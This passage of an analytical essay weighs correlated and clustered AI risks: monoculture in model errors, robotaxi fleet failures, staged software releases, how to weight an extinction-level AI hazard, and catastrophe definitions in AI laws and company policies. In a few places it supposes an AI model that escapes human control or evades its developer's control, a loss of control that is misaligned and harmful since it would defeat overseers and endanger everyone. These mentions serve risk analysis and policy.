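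To encourage honest answers, the experimenters drew a random price between €0 and €20. Anyone who had offered more than that price paid it and was safe, while the others kept their money and the risk. Under this rule, people do best by offering the most they would pay for the protection.

| Version | Each person's risk | Average loss | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 5% | €1 | €2.21 |
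| One draw for everyone | 5% | €1 | €1.92 |

The average offer was 13% lower for the shared risk, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. Manghi and Di Cagno call this the *shared burden effect*. They interpret it as a tendency to see shared dangers as less severe, and suggest that it helps explain why societies spend too little preparing for disasters.

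The experiment can't show that the participants were making a mistake. Some may have minded the loss less if everyone else suffered it too, because they would have nobody to envy. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that sharing a risk makes people less sensitive to losses, but participants' measured sensitivity to losses did not predict how much less they offered for the shared risk.

The participants also said how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would pay to remove the risk of a fatal illness or of nuclear war. They offered about €54,500 to avoid the illness and €41,700 to avoid the war. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with the €20, because the two dangers differ in much more than whether people share them, including how likely they seem.

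Both versions of the €20 gamble give everyone the same individual risk, so they test attitudes to clustering but not how people weigh it against equality. They also concern people's own money, and someone who would pay less to escape a shared loss might still think that an official should do more to prevent one. But if the same difference held for risks of death, a government that valued safety by what people would pay for their own protection would spend less on preventing shared disasters, which is the opposite of what Sunstein recommends.

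## How shared AI systems tie people's risks together

Software can make many people's separate risks depend on the same event, even when its purpose is to make people safer. The car navigation system that Bernard and colleagues mention evens out drivers' risks by making up for differences in driving skill and in the cars' safety features. But every car then runs the same program, so a single bug could affect all of them at once.

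### A million drivers

Suppose a million drivers use the road, and half have a 1.5 in 10,000 risk of dying on it each year while the other half have a 0.5 in 10,000 risk. The navigation system changes everyone's risk to 1 in 10,000, so expected deaths stay at 100 a year. If the drivers' risks are independent both before and after this change, Keeney's conflict is negligible, because the variance of the annual death toll rises only from 99.9875 to 99.99.

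Correlation has a much larger effect, because a correlation of ρ between every pair of N drivers multiplies the variance in deaths by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. If the risks are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 10 deaths. If ρ is 0.001, the variance is about 1,001 times as large and the standard deviation is about 316, although expected deaths are still 100 and each driver's risk is still 1 in 10,000. Even this small correlation is well above the critical correlation for equalising two drivers' risks, which is about −0.000025 here.

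The standard deviation doesn't show what a bad year would look like. A correlation of about 0.001 could mean a 1 in 11 chance each year of a bug that kills 1,100 drivers, with no deaths in other years. It could also mean about 90 deaths in an ordinary year and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a bug that kills 10,000. In the second case, there is a 95% chance that the bug wouldn't occur in fifty years. The accident records would then look just like those of drivers with independent risks.

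Adding more users does not average out the shared part of the risk. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the same reasoning to an average instead of a total. If one person's variance is σ², the variance of the average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. For a hundred million drivers with independent risks, the standard deviation is 100 deaths, or 1% of the expected 10,000. With a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation is about 31,600, more than three times the expected number.

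### Fleets and services that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. According to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026), some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported that nobody was injured and that police suspected a system failure. Human-driven cars also break down, but rarely a hundred at once.

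A shared support system can also link the risks of cars that are working properly. The Next Web (2026) reported that when a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, a spike in requests for help overwhelmed the support system for Waymo's robotaxis, and dozens of cars stopped in place. A few requests would probably have caused no trouble, so each car's risk depended on how many others needed help.

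Using AI systems from several companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently either. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause. The outages may have been a coincidence, or the services may have relied on the same component without their users knowing.

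### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone and nothing unexpected happens. For instance, if two firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, the second repeats the first one's mistakes instead of judging the applicants independently.

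The obvious remedy is to use different models, but their mistakes often coincide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
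| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two accurate models could both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly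 correlated errors. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

Extra copies of one model add very little independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a 2026 experiment with simulated markets, found an error correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model. At that correlation, ten agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters (N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

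Whether two systems fail on the same occasion matters more for safety than whether they give the same wrong answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. They combined five programs at a time and counted a test as passed if most of the five passed it. This raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle, where a backup is most useful.

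The studies disagree about whether better models fail more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures, while Kim and colleagues' data showed the opposite pattern. But the first study measured which tests a program failed, and the second measured whether two wrong answers matched. Ross and colleagues compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios, after removing the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They found that more capable pairs behaved more alike, whether or not they shared a provider.

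Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders with accurate information brought prices closer to true values than random traders did. But when they all read the same commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

### One fault for everyone, or one person rejected everywhere

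The robotaxi failure affected many people at once. Critics of monoculture often worry about a different problem, in which every system fails the same person. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022) call this *outcome homogenization*. They found that systems with the same training data were reliably more likely to fail the same people, but results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model.

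Suppose four firms each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If all four use the same model to choose, 25 applicants get four interviews each and 75 get none. If the firms choose independently, only about 32 get none. The firms hold 100 interviews in both cases, so the total number of rejections is the same, and the harm comes from how those rejections are distributed among applicants.

The bug in every car resembles the "shared fate" hazard in the example of the two doctors, which is equal but catastrophic. A model that wrongly rejects the same person everywhere resembles "Ann alone", which is unequal but not catastrophic. The second pattern can also kill people. If every hospital uses a diagnostic model that misses one rare form of a disease, yearly deaths may be steady and few, but a second opinion won't help patients with that form.

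Kim and colleagues measured exclusion using real résumés and job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion was necessarily a mistake.

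Many employers already share a supplier. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), however, disputes the claim that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out of every opportunity. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because firms hire a similar number of people either way and applicants with several offers can choose the job they prefer.

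### Several models instead of one

A regulator could divide the million drivers equally among four navigation systems. If the systems are equally safe, each driver's risk stays at 1 in 10,000 and expected deaths stay at 100. The effect on the death toll depends on whether the systems tend to fail together. Suppose two drivers with the same system have a correlation of 0.001:

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of deaths |
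|---|---|
| One system for everyone | 316 |
| Four systems, correlation of 0.5 between their faults | 250 |
| Four systems with independent faults | 158 |

Adding more systems would lower the standard deviation towards 10 if their faults were independent, but only towards about 224 if the faults had a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bug that kills 1 in 100 of its users. Dividing a million drivers among four systems instead of one cuts the deaths from one bug from 10,000 to 2,500, but raises the chance that at least one system has a bug to almost 4 in 1,000. A catastrophe-averse planner would accept this exchange, since expected deaths don't change. But if the four systems aren't equally safe, some drivers face more danger than others, and those who can afford only the cheapest system may be at the highest risk.

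Another option is to install three systems in every car and follow the majority. Everyone still has the same protection, and expected deaths fall. If each system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. But if a quarter of each system's faults come from a cause that affects all three, that chance rises to about 1 in 4,000. The failure would still reach every car, so a majority vote makes the largest disaster less likely but does not reduce its size, as dividing drivers among systems would.

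A majority vote among AI models cannot correct an error that they all share. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of questions on average. A group of leading models did so for 9% of questions when they could consult retrieved documents.

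Choosing models that differ from one another reduces shared errors a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much structure the responses of 38 models shared by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink pairs of responses together. Models with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen with this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Developers may also be able to reduce overlap during training with *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a method that aims to make accurate predictors less likely to err together.

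### Releasing software in stages

A company can also limit the harm from a shared fault by giving new software to a few users first. Suppose an update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a bug that soon kills 1 in 100 of the drivers who install it. If all million drivers install the update at once, the bug would kill about 10,000. If 10,000 drivers install it first and the company withdraws it when the bug appears, the bug would kill about 100. Releasing the update to the smaller group first therefore reduces expected deaths from 10 to 0.1.

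The early users face a 1 in 100,000 risk from the bug, and everyone else faces none. This is less equal than a simultaneous release, but it makes everyone else safer without making the early users worse off. The early users can still ask why they had to go first. If the company picks them at random, every driver faces the same 1 in 10 million risk before the draw.

Companies often choose by location instead. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go returned to Wuhan's outlying districts in August and avoided the busy centre. Quieter roads may reduce the number of people in danger, but the remaining risk falls on residents of those districts, including pedestrians who never use the service. The report also said the company had not disclosed the cause of the March failure, which makes it harder to judge whether a limited restart would reveal the same fault.

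Some faults don't show up in a small trial. If a bug doubles each driver's yearly risk of death from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths in a trial of 10,000 drivers rises from one to two a year, which is too small a difference to detect. But a full release would add about 100 deaths a year. A bug triggered by a future date could also pass the trial and later affect every car. Waymo's trouble in San Francisco arose because many cars sent requests at once, a problem that a test with a few cars could easily miss.

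Waiting also leads to some deaths if the update makes driving safer. Suppose the update cuts each driver's ordinary risk by a tenth, from 10 to 9 in 100,000 a year. A one-month trial delays that benefit for 990,000 drivers, which adds about 0.8 expected deaths, compared with the 9.9 prevented by catching the bug early. A year-long trial would cause as many deaths on average as it prevented. Each driver's total risk that year would be 1 in 10,000 whether the company released the update in stages or all at once, because the benefit of the update exactly offsets the risk of the bug. A catastrophe-averse planner could therefore choose the year-long trial, which cuts the bug's possible death toll from 10,000 to 100, without raising anyone's risk or making the risks less equal.

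## Weighting an AI harm that reaches everyone at once

A bug in a navigation system could kill thousands of drivers and still leave most people unharmed. AI might also cause disasters with no survivors, for instance if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Suppose errors in medical advice, driving and machinery give each of the world's 8 billion people an independent one in a million risk of death. Alternatively, suppose there is a one in a million chance that a single AI system kills everyone.

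### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

| | Scattered deaths | Shared hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | 89 | 8 million |
| Likely result | About 7,800 to 8,200 deaths | No deaths |

Everyone's risk is the same under both hazards, so risk equity and ex ante rules give no reason to prefer either. A utilitarian is also indifferent between them, and cost-benefit analysis with a single VSL of $8 million values removing either hazard at $64 billion.

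A planner who does prefer one must therefore care about how deaths cluster. Suppose the harm of d deaths is d^g, the disutility function that Rheinberger and Treich use, with the exponent written here as g. The scattered death toll is so close to 8,000 that its expected harm is almost exactly 8,000^g. The shared hazard kills a million times as many people, with a probability of one in a million. Its expected harm relative to the scattered deaths is therefore:

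(1,000,000)^g / 1,000,000 = (1,000,000)^(g − 1)

| Exponent g | Harm of the shared hazard, relative to scattered deaths | Number of certain deaths that would be as bad as the shared hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | About 1/9 | 580 |
| 1 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 1.2 | About 16 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 8 million |

The last column shows, for each exponent, the most deaths a planner would accept to remove the one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. The limit is 80,000 with an exponent of 1.2 and about 580 with an exponent of 0.84.

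Rheinberger estimated the exponent of 0.84 in 2010 from people's choices between road-safety policies. Rheinberger and Treich report that estimate and also discuss the quadratic case, where the exponent is 2. The exponent of 1.2 is an illustration of mild catastrophe aversion. The relative harms and the equivalent numbers of deaths follow from the definitions by arithmetic.

The road-safety estimate is a weak guide to a disaster of this size. The participants considered between one and six deaths a year, so applying their answers to 8 billion people extrapolates them by a factor of more than a billion. Road accidents are also familiar, and drivers have some control over them. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents.

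One explanation for exponents below 1 is *psychophysical numbing*, in which people struggle to feel the difference between one large number of deaths and another. A planner who regards numbing as a failure of imagination has no reason to copy it when weighting deaths.

Some regulators have used a different formula, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected deaths. In Rheinberger and Treich's description of this rule, the multiple is above 1. With a multiple of 2, the scattered deaths score about 8,200 and the shared hazard about 16 million, so the shared hazard counts as roughly 2,000 times as bad.

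The equally distributed equivalent gives the opposite ranking. With the square root, the equivalent is (1 − d/n)², so the certain loss of one person in a million lowers it by about two in a million. The shared hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of lowering it from 1 to 0, an expected loss of one in a million. The planner therefore rates the shared hazard half as bad as the scattered deaths. With the cube root, it is a third as bad. Under leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off person, it is a millionth as bad. The formula is Fleurbaey's, and the figures for 8 billion people are again arithmetic.

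These calculations also treat the 8,000 scattered deaths as one outcome. If the planner scores each death separately, the scattered harm is 8,000 whatever the exponent, and with an exponent of 1.2 the shared hazard is 96 times as bad instead of 16. Stefánsson discusses this problem in connection with the philosopher Martin Peterson's definition of a catastrophic outcome as one whose value falls below some threshold. If a higher speed limit leads to 155 extra road deaths, it may be natural to count them as one outcome because one decision caused them, but if the same deaths have no common cause, it may be more natural to count 155 outcomes. Scattered AI deaths could count as one outcome if they come from one company's release, or as many if they come from thousands of unrelated products.

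Further harm to survivors can justify giving extra weight to smaller disasters, but not to the shared hazard, which would leave no survivors to mourn or to go without hospitals or food. The scattered deaths do leave mourners. If each victim has five close relatives, and each bereavement is a twentieth as bad as a death, the scattered hazard is as bad as 10,000 deaths. A planner who counts only the well-being of people alive today would then think the shared hazard somewhat better.

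### People who would live later

The most distinctive feature of everyone dying seems to be that it prevents later generations from existing. Fleurbaey holds that a planner should count those generations directly.

Suppose that 80 billion people, ten times today's population, will live in the future if humanity survives. The shared hazard then puts 88 billion lives at risk, so its expected loss rises from 8,000 lives to 88,000. If the scattered deaths do not change how many people live later, the shared hazard is 11 times as bad. An exponent of about 1.17 would give the same result without counting future people, since a million to the power of 0.17 is roughly 11.

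The match holds only for this one hazard. Suppose instead that there is a two in a million chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity at random. Everyone's risk is still one in a million, and expected deaths are still 8,000. With an exponent of 1.17, this disaster is more than nine times as bad as the scattered deaths and almost as bad as the one that kills everyone. But if the 4 billion survivors rebuilt the population, most of the 80 billion later lives would still take place, so a planner who counts those lives directly would give this disaster little extra weight for them.

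The comparison also depends on probability. If the shared hazard and the individual risks in the scattered case were both 1 in 1,000, the exponent of 1.17 would make the shared hazard only about three times as bad, while a direct count of future people would still make it 11 times as bad. A planner whose real concern is later generations should therefore count them directly, because a curved function gets the right answer only by coincidence.

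A planner who multiplies the harm by 11 to account for future people, and by 11 again because clustered deaths seem worse, treats the shared hazard as 121 times as bad. If clustered deaths seem worse because they threaten later generations, the planner has counted the same loss twice. The second factor needs a separate justification, such as the loss of languages, art and knowledge that matter in themselves.

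The factor of 11 also depends on whether the population recovers from the scattered deaths. Some of the 8,000 victims would have had children. If the later population were smaller by the same proportion, one in a million, the scattered deaths would prevent 80,000 of the 80 billion future lives. The shared hazard also prevents 80,000 future lives on average, so the two hazards would again be equally bad. The extra weight is therefore justified only if a population recovers from small losses but not from extinction. That seems plausible, because the number of people alive in two centuries probably depends far more on resources and family choices than on 8,000 deaths today. But a planner has to state this demographic assumption explicitly.

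Philosophers disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss at all. On one view, the world is worse off by everything good that the life would have contained. On another, an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are not there to be harmed. A planner who is unsure might count each missing future life as some fraction of a death:

| Weight of a life never begun, compared with a death | 80 billion future lives | 8 trillion future lives |
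|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 101 |
| 1 | 11 | 1,001 |

The table shows how many times as bad the shared hazard is as the scattered deaths, with no other adjustment for the deaths happening together. The length of humanity's future affects the result as much as the moral weight does, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

Counting future people can also reverse the verdict of a planner who otherwise accepts catastrophes. Fleurbaey's formal model has a fixed population, so it assigns no well-being to someone who may never exist. If the planner assigns such a person a well-being of zero, the same as someone who dies, the square-root equivalent makes the shared hazard 5.5 times as bad as the scattered deaths in a population of 88 billion. Without future people, it was half as bad. This treats never being born as equivalent to death, which many people would reject.

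In 2004, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to put a price on extinction. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he multiplied an expected population of 12 billion in 2100 by $28 million per person, for a total of $336 quadrillion. He deliberately set the figure per person high to reflect the horror of extinction. It is three and a half times the usual $8 million, a ratio that corresponds to an exponent of about 1.09 for a one in a million hazard. Others have argued that Posner's total is far too small.

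### When nobody knows the probability

All these comparisons assume that the chance of the shared hazard is one in a million, but no such figure is available for AI. Stefánsson distinguishes hazards by how much people know about their likelihood. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence. Some researchers say only that the probability of a climate catastrophe is at least 10%. Stefánsson argues that there are no reliable probabilities for human extinction caused by AI, nor reliable comparisons with the likelihood of other events. Experts may offer numbers, but they would readily admit that these are guesses.

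Keeney's definition of a catastrophic risk relies on exact probabilities. Stefánsson concludes that it cannot classify the danger from AI at all, although most people would call that danger catastrophic.

Disagreement about the probability can easily matter more than disagreement about clustering. If one government puts the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone at 1 in 10 million and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, their estimates of expected deaths are 800 and 8 million. Those estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of 16 for the planner with an exponent of 1.2. The exponent also matters less as the probability rises. At 1 in 10, the same exponent makes the shared hazard only 1.6 times as bad as scattered deaths with the same expected total. For someone who believes the chance is that high, the 800 million expected deaths are enough to make AI safety a priority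 without catastrophe aversion.

Fleurbaey's planner uses only its own best estimate of the probabilities. This keeps the planner's decisions consistent but does not help planners with different estimates agree.

Several decision rules don't require an exact probability. Under *maxmin expected utility*, policies are ranked by their worst expected result across a range of probabilities. Suppose the planner is confident that the chance of the shared hazard lies between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths then range from 800 to 80,000, and the planner uses 80,000. The planner therefore treats the shared hazard as ten times as bad as scattered deaths with a known expected total of 8,000, even if the planner is neutral about clustering. A milder rule uses a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, the result is 40,400 deaths, about five times the scattered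 total.

The range is hard to choose for an AI catastrophe, because people disagree about its probability and also about where a reasonable range would end. If the upper limit were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, the planner using the cautious rule would act as if 80 million deaths were expected.

Another rule, plain *maxmin*, seems suited to cases where nothing is known, because it ignores probabilities and compares options only by their worst possible outcome. It treats the two hazards as equally bad, since independent risks could also kill all 8 billion people, although the probability of that has about 48 billion zeros after the decimal point. It also gives no reason to stop building dangerous AI if humanity might die out anyway, for instance from an asteroid strike. To get useful advice from the rule, a planner has to ignore some outcomes as too unlikely, which requires judging probabilities.

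Regulators often disregard very small risks, which lawyers call *de minimis*. Stefánsson warns that this can go wrong when there are many such risks. If a regulator approves each chemical because its own risk is trivial, their combined risk may still be significant. Similarly, if a thousand AI models are released, each with an independent one in a million chance of killing everyone, the chance that one of them does so is about 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths.

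A planner can also wait for better evidence. Suppose a year's delay would allow tests that cut the chance of the shared hazard from 10 in a million to 1 in a million. This would save 72,000 lives on average, so a planner who is neutral about clustering should wait if the delay would cause fewer deaths than that, for example because medicines arrive later. A planner who uses an exponent of 1.2 would accept more deaths from the delay.

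The example treats the probability as something people can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the risks of building AI depend on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. These choices include which safeguards a developer tests and whether it holds back a model that seems unsafe. A regulator can sometimes choose between safeguards without knowing the overall probability of disaster. If two safeguards cost the same and one clearly prevents everything the other does and more, it is the better choice whether extinction is a remote possibility or a likely one. The regulator does need to estimate probabilities when a safeguard against a shared disaster competes for money with one that prevents scattered deaths.

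### Equal exposure, unequal benefits

Expected utility theory implies that some small chance of extinction is worth accepting for a modest gain. Stefánsson's example is a project that would raise world economic output by 0.1%. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, but Stefánsson points out that someone may cross a road to pick up a $10 bill despite a slight risk of being run over.

The person who crosses the road bears the whole risk and keeps the whole $10. With an AI system that could kill everyone, the risk is shared equally but the gains may not be. Suppose the system has benefits worth 16,000 lives in total, twice the 8,000 expected deaths. The result for each person depends on who receives those benefits:

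| Who benefits | Change for those who benefit | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion people equally | +0.000001 | None are left out |
| 80 million people, 1% of the population | +0.0002 | −0.000001 |

The changes are in each person's expected well-being, on a scale where a life counts as 1. A utilitarian approves of the system in both cases, because the total gain is the same. Both cases also satisfy risk equity, since everyone faces the same risk of death. But in the second case, 99% of people accept a danger purely for others' benefit.

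Sharing the gains could solve this. If the 80 million passed on about half of their benefits, they could compensate everyone else for the risk and still be better off. The payment would have to reach almost 8 billion people, most of whom have no connection with the company or government that made the decision. Without it, equal exposure to the danger does not make the arrangement fair, because, as Fishburn and Sarin argued, fairness depends on benefits and risks together.

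Fleurbaey's defence of collective gambles is also limited, because the principle of Pareto for equal risk applies only when everyone is equally well off in each possible outcome. The islanders who wanted a gas supply could meet that condition, but the world's population does not, because some people will be rich and healthy and others poor and ill if the disaster does not happen. The principle therefore does not directly support an AI developer's claim that the gamble is good for humanity on average, and it would not automatically do so even if everybody expected to gain.

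Equal probabilities of death can also involve unequal losses. A child and an 80-year-old may both face a one-in-a-million risk of death, but the child stands to lose many more years of life. A planner who measures individual risk by the probability of death, rather than by expected years of life lost, treats them alike.

Another problem is that nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people whether they accept the risk of an AI disaster, whereas the islanders all agreed to the gas supply. Asking each person is impossible, and giving everyone a veto would also stop ordinary activities such as flying aircraft over houses. In practice, consent has to come through elected governments and agreements between them, which represent some people much better than others and cannot represent future generations directly.

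Lack of consent is an objection to imposing a risk on people, whether or not their deaths would be clustered. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi may never have agreed to share the road with it. But people can often avoid a scattered hazard. A patient can refuse an AI diagnosis, and a country can ban driverless cars. Neither can escape a shared hazard, because a person who never uses AI, in a country that forbids it, faces the same one-in-a-million risk as the developer. A planner who thinks people should be able to refuse a danger therefore has a reason to give the shared hazard more weight, separate from any concern about the number of deaths.

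### Where AI laws draw the line

The main American laws on advanced AI define a catastrophe partly by the number of people harmed. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in "a single incident", to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

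The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definition. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

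The definition treats equal numbers of deaths very differently. Suppose an AI model causes 8,000 deaths in one of the three specified ways, and nobody else is hurt:

| Pattern | More than 50 people in a single incident? |
|---|---|
| 8,000 incidents with one death each | No |
| 160 incidents with 50 deaths each | No |
| One incident with 8,000 deaths | Yes |
| A one in a million chance that all 8 billion people die | Yes, if the risk is "material" |

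This is a threshold definition like the one Peterson proposed, and it differs from catastrophe aversion in the technical sense. Above the threshold, the size of the disaster makes no difference, so an incident that harms 51 people falls into the same category as one that kills everyone. A developer who wanted only to minimise the expected number of incidents above the threshold would prefer the one in a million chance of extinction to a certain incident that kills 51 people. The laws do not require this, but the definition gives developers no reason to prioritise preventing the larger disaster.

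Britain's HSE also used 50 deaths in its criterion for large industrial accidents, but it specified a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, whereas the American laws give no probability. A one in a million chance that everyone dies amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, yet a developer might argue that anything so unlikely is not material.

If a regulator extended HSE's criterion to other sizes of accident with a slope of 1, the limit for an accident that kills 8 billion people would be 1 in 800 billion a year. A yearly risk of one in a million would be 800,000 times that limit. The limit for accidents that kill at least one person would be 1 in 100 a year, and 8,000 separate deaths a year would also be 800,000 times the limit. HSE designed its criterion for single industrial sites, not for hazards of this size, but the comparison shows how a rule that includes frequencies can treat the two hazards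 equally, which the American definition cannot do.

Neither law defines "incident" on its own, so if one faulty model caused deaths in thousands of places over several months, a court might count one incident or thousands. Stefánsson's suggestion that deaths from a single decision can form a single outcome would favour counting one, at least if all the deaths followed from the same release. The three kinds of behaviour narrow the definition further. A navigation bug that killed 10,000 drivers in an hour would probably not count, because the software did not help make a weapon, commit what would be a crime if a person did it, or evade anyone's control.

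The laws also cover smaller harms. Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes a death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. They must also report if someone is hurt because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, were stolen or tampered with. Developers have 15 days to report in California (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and will have 72 hours in New York. From 2027, California must also publish yearly summaries of these reports, which could reveal a rise in scattered deaths that no single report would show. But the reports do not cover scattered deaths that happen while a model is under control, such as those from bad medical advice.

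Such a threshold can be justified even if clustered deaths are no worse than scattered ones. Courts and product-safety agencies already deal with individual deaths, and a company can compensate one family. It cannot compensate a whole city, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue it. A lawmaker who thinks all deaths are equally bad could therefore still write special rules for the accidents that ordinary law handles worst. On this reading, the threshold determines which laws apply and does not imply that scattered deaths matter less. This defence works only if other laws cover scattered harms, so it is weakest where no agency is responsible for the scattered harms of AI.

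From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The definition of catastrophic risk is not among them, so any change to its 50-person threshold or single-incident condition would have to come from outside this review.

The European Union took a broader approach. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the chapter mainly covers four duties under the Act, including assessing *systemic risks* and reporting serious incidents. The Act defines a systemic risk by a model's reach and its effects on matters such as public health and safety.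 It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to occur in a single incident. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person. Scattered deaths can therefore count towards a systemic risk if they are widespread enough, but the Act doesn't specify how many that would take, so companies have more room to disagree with regulators.

Companies also set their own rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework for catastrophic risks in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is much higher than California's, although OpenAI did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

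Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version dates from July, grew out of a different method. Its list of changes describes thresholds based on what a model can do, such as help to produce new chemical or biological weapons, or double the pace of AI progress. A threshold of this kind lets a company act before anyone has estimated how many people might die. But it suits hazards that depend on one dangerous ability better than harms that build up from millions of ordinary uses, since no single ability marks the point at which those harms become serious.

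Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also included reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Adding up the risks helps guard against overlooking many small risks that each look trivial, but only within one company. If 12 companies each kept their own chance of killing everyone to one in a million a year, and those chances were independent, every person on Earth would face a yearly risk of about 12 in a million. No single company's report would cover all of the resulting 96,000 expected deaths a year.
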